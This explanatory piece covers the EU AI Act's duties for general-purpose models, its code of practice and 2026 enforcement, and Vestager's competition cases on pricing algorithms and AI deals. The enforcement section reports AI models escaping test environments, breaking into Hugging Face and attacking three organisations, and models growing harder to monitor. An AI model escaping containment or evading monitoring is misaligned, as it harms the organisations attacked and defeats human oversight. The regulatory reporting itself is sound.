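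In November France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish a standard description of each model, with no penalties at first. The three governments feared that binding duties would hold back young companies such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which hoped to compete with OpenAI. Parliament's representatives walked out of one meeting in protest.

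The three governments also argued on principle that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology, because the risk lies in how people use it. Vestager had presented the Act in almost the same way in 2021, but this approach works badly for a model that thousands of companies build on, because each company would have to look for the same hidden flaws without access to the training data. Small European firms would have had to do much of that work. The approach also doesn't deal with a model that causes damage before anyone has applied it to a particular use, for instance during testing.

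The compromise gave each side something. It kept developers' duties in the law, backed by fines, as Parliament wanted, but applied the heaviest duties only to the most powerful models. It also kept the idea of a code as a way for companies to show that they comply.

### Two levels of duties

The Act now sets basic duties for providers of general-purpose AI models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm.

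| | General-purpose AI models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Models that can perform many different tasks | Presumed above 10^25 training operations; the Commission can designate others |
| Duties | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training content | All of these, plus testing the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity |
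| Free and open-source models | Exempt from the first two duties | No exemption |

The bank in the earlier example lacked the information meant for other companies. With it, the bank should learn enough about the model's abilities and limits to meet its own duties, although it still has no right to inspect the training data.

The 10^25 threshold refers to the number of calculations a computer performs while training the model. Engineers estimate this by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, and the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks.

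This makes the rule easy to apply, but the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods let a developer get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a model below the threshold can be more capable than an older one above it. The Commission can therefore change the threshold or designate a smaller model, and a provider can argue that its large model poses no systemic risk. Unlike Vestager's 2021 framework, EU law now regulates some models for what they can do, before anyone has chosen a use for them.

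### Loss of control in the code of practice

The Act gives little detail on how a company should assess a systemic risk. That detail is in the code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, governments and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups working on systemic risk. The first draft appeared in November 2024, about two weeks before Vestager left the Commission, and the final version in July 2025.

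Providers that sign the chapter on safety and security must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The drafters listed deception, self-replication and resistance to new goals among the possible causes. Before releasing a model, a signatory must decide how much of each risk it will accept, test the model against that limit and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

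Companies now have to look for early signs of loss of control, the main way many signatories of the 2023 statement thought human extinction could happen. The code does not require companies to estimate the chance of extinction.

The first draft of the code included large-scale discrimination in its main list of systemic risks, but the final list of four leaves it out. Signatories must still consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions such threats alongside loss of control. But for general-purpose models, the drafters gave priority to the kind of danger that Vestager had ranked below discrimination.

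She could reply that discrimination happens in particular uses, such as lending, which the high-risk rules cover. But the EU has postponed those rules. According to Uuk, from 2 December 2027 lenders and others must assess how high-risk systems affect people's rights.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code of practice. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. This legal obligation is the biggest difference from the code Vestager proposed in Luleå, which a company could have ignored.

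### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a little over two years after Luleå and slightly sooner than Vestager had predicted. For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

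The first test came from the kind of incident the loss-of-control rules address. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

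There is dispute over whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. When the deal was struck, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted that only finished systems and models would fall under the Act. Some lawyers conclude that it does not cover escapes during testing, which is when both of these happened. However, providers must assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as its use, and the Commission's guidelines treat the main training run as the start of a model's lifecycle. On that view, a serious escape is evidence that the provider assessed the risks poorly.

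The Commission also has few people to do this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company has used. A company that understated this figure could make its model appear to fall below the threshold.

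In early December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not yet fined any developer under the rules for general-purpose models.

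## Competition, AI companies and the charge that regulation holds Europe back

Competition law gave Vestager power over companies' software years before the AI Act existed. On 16 March 2017 she spoke about pricing algorithms at a conference held by Germany's competition authority in Berlin. Out-Law News' *Concern over collusion through algorithms raised by EU competition regulator* quotes her warning that companies "can't escape responsibility for collusion by hiding behind a computer program". She also said she might impose heavier fines on companies that used software to break the rules (Foo, 2017, *EU's Vestager warns companies against abusing algorithms*).

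Pricing software was already common. In a Commission inquiry into online shopping, two-thirds of retailers said they tracked competitors' prices automatically, and some let the software change their own prices in response, according to K&L Gates' *EU Commissioner Warns Companies of Potentially Unlawful Use of Pricing Algorithms* (2017). This often helps customers, because a shop that spots a lower price can beat it within minutes. But it can also go wrong without any collusion. *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law* (2025) describes two Amazon sellers of a book called *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's program always set its price just below the other's, while the other's program always charged 27% more than the first. The book's price eventually rose to more than $23 million, which takes about 55 rounds from a starting price of $50.

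### How software can keep prices high

Cartels have always suffered from cheating, and Vestager said in Berlin that price monitoring makes them last longer by removing the reward for it. Suppose two shops each earn €100 a day at an agreed high price and would earn €40 a day if they competed. A shop that secretly undercuts the other earns €170 a day until its partner notices. If that takes a month, the cheat gains €2,100, then loses it over the next 35 days of ordinary competition. If the partner's software detects the cut within an hour, the cheat gains about €3 and loses it in the next 70 minutes.

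The simplest case is a cartel that people agree on and software carries out. Two British poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon. GB eye set its program to match Trod's price unless a third seller was cheaper, and Trod set its program to ignore GB eye. Employees emailed each other to complain when the software seemed broken. In 2016 the UK's competition authority fined Trod £163,371 and gave GB eye immunity for reporting the cartel.

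Competitors can also coordinate through a shared supplier without talking to each other. Eturas, which ran a booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies, messaged them that the system would cap their discounts at 3%, then applied the cap. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that authorities could presume an agency had taken part in the coordination if it knew of the message and did nothing. Proof that Eturas had sent the message was not enough, because an agency might never have read it. An agency could rebut the presumption by objecting openly, reporting the cap or regularly giving discounts above 3%.

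The hardest case involves no agreement and no shared supplier. Emilio Calvano and colleagues let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program kept an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the most recent prices. It tried prices at random at first, then increasingly chose those that had been profitable. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, though usually less than a monopolist would, and to punish a competitor that cut its price. Nobody had told them to do this, and they could communicate only through their prices.

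Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins did not change when one adopted pricing software but rose by 28% when both did. They had to infer from sudden changes in pricing which stations had adopted the software. Higher prices also do not prove collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research by Brown and MacKay in which one seller's faster pricing technology raised prices for all sellers. A slower competitor knows that the faster one will respond to any price cut immediately, so it has less reason to cut prices.

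Differences between companies may also protect customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that collusion among pricing agents built on large language models is harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others, because the impatient ones have more to gain from undercutting now. The programs used in laboratory experiments are often near-copies of each other, so the results may overstate the risk of collusion.

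### What EU law reaches, and compliance by design

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. It clearly covers the poster cartel, and after the Eturas ruling it covers shared software if the companies knew what the software was doing. Van Bael & Bellis' *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) points out that, under this test, companies may reduce their legal risk by knowing less about how a supplier's pricing tool works and who else uses it.

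Programs that independently learn to keep prices high probably fall outside Article 101, because the Court allows companies to "adapt themselves intelligently" to what their competitors do. This has always protected managers who only watch each other's prices. The Commission could try Article 102, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, including one that several companies hold together (collective dominance). In guidelines adopted on 3 September 2026, the European Commission (2026) wrote that it may find collective dominance more often as the use of algorithms grows, because algorithms help companies coordinate and monitor each other even in complicated markets. But dominance is legal in itself, and these guidelines deal with companies that shut out competitors. Petrol stations whose software has learned to overcharge drivers may not be shutting anyone out.

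In Berlin, Vestager argued for compliance by design. She compared it to data protection, which companies have to build into a service from the start, and said they must build pricing algorithms "in a way that doesn't allow them to collude". A poster seller can comply easily by not putting a competitor on an ignore list. A company that buys a shared tool can ask where its data comes from and refuse to supply confidential prices. Wiggers (2026), in *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing*, also advises companies to record their settings and review any major change to the software.

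It is much less clear what the designer of a self-learning program should do. The designer could test the program against copies of itself and other programs before launch to see whether prices settle above the competitive level, but would need to know what that level is. Stopping the program from reacting to competitors' prices is another option, but would make it worse at competing. *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law* suggests programming in competition law as developers program in the rules of Go. But competition law is less exact than the rules of Go. Lawyers still argue about where intelligent adaptation ends and collusion begins, so Vestager was asking companies to prevent something that the law does not clearly forbid.

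In July 2018 the Commission, under Vestager as competition commissioner, fined Asus, Denon & Marantz, Philips and Pioneer a total of €111 million for stopping online shops from setting their own prices. The manufacturers used monitoring software to find discounts and threatened the shops responsible. Because other shops' programs copied prices automatically, forcing one discounter to charge more raised prices elsewhere. That May, Vestager had said the Commission would like its own algorithms to search for collusion, since not all algorithms "will have been to law school", as Competition Policy International reported.

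A similar search is now under way. Linsey McCallum, the acting head of the Commission's competition department, said in March 2026 that a large review of pricing algorithms had found "red flags" (Crofts, 2026, *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says*). A colleague had said in July 2025 that several cartel investigations involved algorithmic pricing. McCallum stressed that the Commission does not have to prove an agreement if companies exchanged sensitive information or engaged in a concerted practice. This helps the Commission pursue companies that share pricing software, but it helps much less when each company's program learns separately.

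### The inputs for generative AI

In January 2024 the Commission asked for evidence on competition in generative AI and began examining agreements between large technology companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU looking at Microsoft’s OpenAI investment* (2024). Vestager was concerned that a new AI company depends on its strongest competitors. It needs thousands of specialised chips, mostly made by Nvidia, and usually rents them in data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell their own AI. It also needs training data, which large platforms collect from their users, and a way to reach customers through phones, office software or messaging apps.

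In *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*, Vestager (2024) warned that large companies could deny competitors the inputs needed for AI, tie AI to products people already use, or buy start-ups and hire away their key staff. She considered partnerships between large companies and AI developers good for competition in principle, because they give developers the computing power they need, but her main worry about them was exclusivity.

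The clearest later case concerned distribution. On 4 December 2025, a year after Vestager left, the Commission opened a formal investigation into a Meta policy that barred general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business tools while Meta's own assistant stayed in the app, Network Law Review reported.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Under the EU Merger Regulation, the Commission could review this as a merger only if Microsoft had gained lasting control, meaning decisive influence over how OpenAI was run. An investment of that size doesn't necessarily give control, and an investor with a small share can have control if it can block the budget or choose the management.

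The events of November 2023 were mixed evidence on whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without Microsoft's agreement, which suggests that Microsoft did not have control. But Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his staff, and OpenAI took him back within days. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat on the board. The Commission had begun studying the companies' relationship before the dismissal.

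In June 2024 Vestager announced that, after a thorough review, the Commission had found that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, but that "the story is not over" (Malay Mail, 2024). She explained in a later speech that Microsoft's investment did not change the structure of the market as long as OpenAI stayed independent and could choose other partners. The Commission has to establish control before it can use merger law to assess whether a deal damages competition, so it did not make that assessment here. Britain's competition authority ended its inquiry in March 2025 with a similar result, finding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

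Antitrust law can apply even when one company does not control another, so Vestager turned to Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI. Microsoft's Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the Commission asked both companies about this exclusivity. If other cloud companies could not offer OpenAI's models, customers who wanted them would have a reason to move to Azure. The Commission also asked about Google's deal to pre-install its small Gemini Nano model on Samsung phones. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership could face EU antitrust probe* (2024) quotes Vestager's prediction that a few companies with "a lot of market power" would lead the commercialisation of AI.

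The questions to Microsoft had not led to a formal case by the time she left office. Microsoft and OpenAI then loosened their arrangement themselves. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, and after a restructuring that October it owned about 27% of OpenAI's commercial arm.

### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, along with most of Inflection's staff. It also paid a reported $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Microsoft bought no shares, and Inflection continued to exist. Vestager promised that such hires would not "slip through our merger control rules" if they amounted to a merger, according to Fortune (2024).

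The Commission regarded Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger because Microsoft had taken over what Inflection needed to compete. But Inflection's sales were far too small for the deal to qualify automatically for EU review. Seven member states therefore asked the Commission to take the case under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, which lets national governments refer smaller deals.

The Commission had relied on this route since 2021, and had encouraged governments to refer deals that they had no power to review under their own laws. It used this route to block the gene-sequencing company Illumina from buying Grail, a cancer-test developer with no sales in Europe. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled the approach unlawful because a country could not refer a case that it had no right to examine itself. All seven states withdrew their requests on Inflection, and the Commission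 took no decision, according to a statement published by TipRanks.

Vestager's remaining options were slower and less certain. Some countries can call in deals below their normal thresholds and then refer them to the Commission, and national authorities can sometimes challenge a merger afterwards as an abuse of dominance. Other authorities' decisions suggest that the lost case might have changed little. Britain also treated the hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger but cleared it in September 2024. In November, Germany's authority said that taking over employees could count as a merger, but it lacked jurisdiction because Inflection had hardly any business in Germany. Still, the Commission never got to test whether Europe had lost an important competitor.

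### The charge that the AI Act stifles innovation

Vestager's competition work aimed to give smaller AI companies a chance against larger ones, and critics of the AI Act argue that the Act does the opposite. On 11 December 2023, three days after negotiators agreed on the Act, Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. France had just opposed binding duties on foundation models. Macron pointed out that Britain would have no such rules for these models, and that all of Europe was far behind the United States and China.

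In his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that overlapping rules and national differences hurt young companies most because, unlike large American companies, they cannot afford the lawyers. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had already asked for a two-year delay.

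Vestager replied that regulation creates a market by making AI trustworthy. In *Margrethe Vestager on the future of AI* (Hemmadi, 2024), she argued that Europe's large public sector has many good uses for AI, but that governments and municipalities would be scared off if a system might discriminate among citizens. She blamed Europe's lag mainly on incomplete capital markets, which make it hard for growing companies to raise money across borders, and on scarce computing power. The Commission was opening public supercomputers to small AI companies to ease that shortage, and the 2026 expert strategy later set a target for computing power.

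She was less convincing about products that American companies withheld from Europe, such as a version of Meta's Llama model. She answered that a company that leaves a market leaves it to someone else. But unless a European competitor has something as good to sell, European customers lose out, as do the start-ups that would have built on the model. Meta's decision had more to do with data protection than with the AI Act, though, so it is weak evidence of the Act's effects.

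### Costs, investment and adoption

The critics have a point about compliance costs. The Commission estimated these at €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system, but a company may also need a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for keeping its products within the rules. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. Even the lower figure is 19% of annual revenue for a start-up that takes in €1 million, while a company with €1 billion would barely notice it. But makers of medical devices and many other regulated companies already have such systems, and most AI applications aren't high-risk.

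The investment figures support Vestager. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investors put $109 billion into AI companies in the United States in 2024 and $4.5 billion in Britain, which has no AI Act, so avoiding the Act had not been enough for Britain to catch up. Draghi's own report also supports her on capital. According to the report, investors raised only 5% of the world's venture capital funds in the EU, compared with 52% in the United States. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Regulation can still discourage some investment. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture deals in the EU fell relative to those in the United States after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018.

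Eurostat found that the share of EU companies with at least ten employees using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. In 2025 it was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania. EU law is the same in both countries, so skills, money and the mix of industries must matter a great deal. Companies that had considered AI and decided against it most often said they lacked expertise, but many also mentioned legal uncertainty.

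These figures do not confirm Vestager's claim that the Act speeds adoption. The high-risk rules were not yet in force, so they could not have made a bank's software fairer or given a municipality a tested system to buy. At most, companies and investors were reacting to what they expected.

### The delay of the high-risk rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. It did so partly for competitiveness and partly because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. Without them, a lender would have to guess what counts as adequate data or testing. Parliament and Council accepted the delay in 2026.

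| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, hiring and welfare decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The 16-month delay affects the decisions Vestager mentioned to the BBC. Until December 2027, the Act does not require a bank to check its mortgage software for biased data or assess the software's effect on people's rights before using it. Applicants still have some protection, though it helps mainly after a refusal. Discrimination law applies, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed that data protection law entitles people to a meaningful explanation of an automated credit assessment.

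The delay will also last longer than 16 months for some people. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches a scoring system in November 2027 can keep using it without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, so a municipality could use a biased welfare system for years before the Act requires anyone to fix it.

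Vestager told Hemmadi that the next Commission should leave research alone but have "legislation that has bite". She said companies were much more likely to keep voluntary promises if there was a law behind them. Fourteen months later, that Commission proposed the delay. Her argument about trust implies that the delay also has an economic cost, because public authorities wary of discrimination must wait longer for systems they can safely buy.
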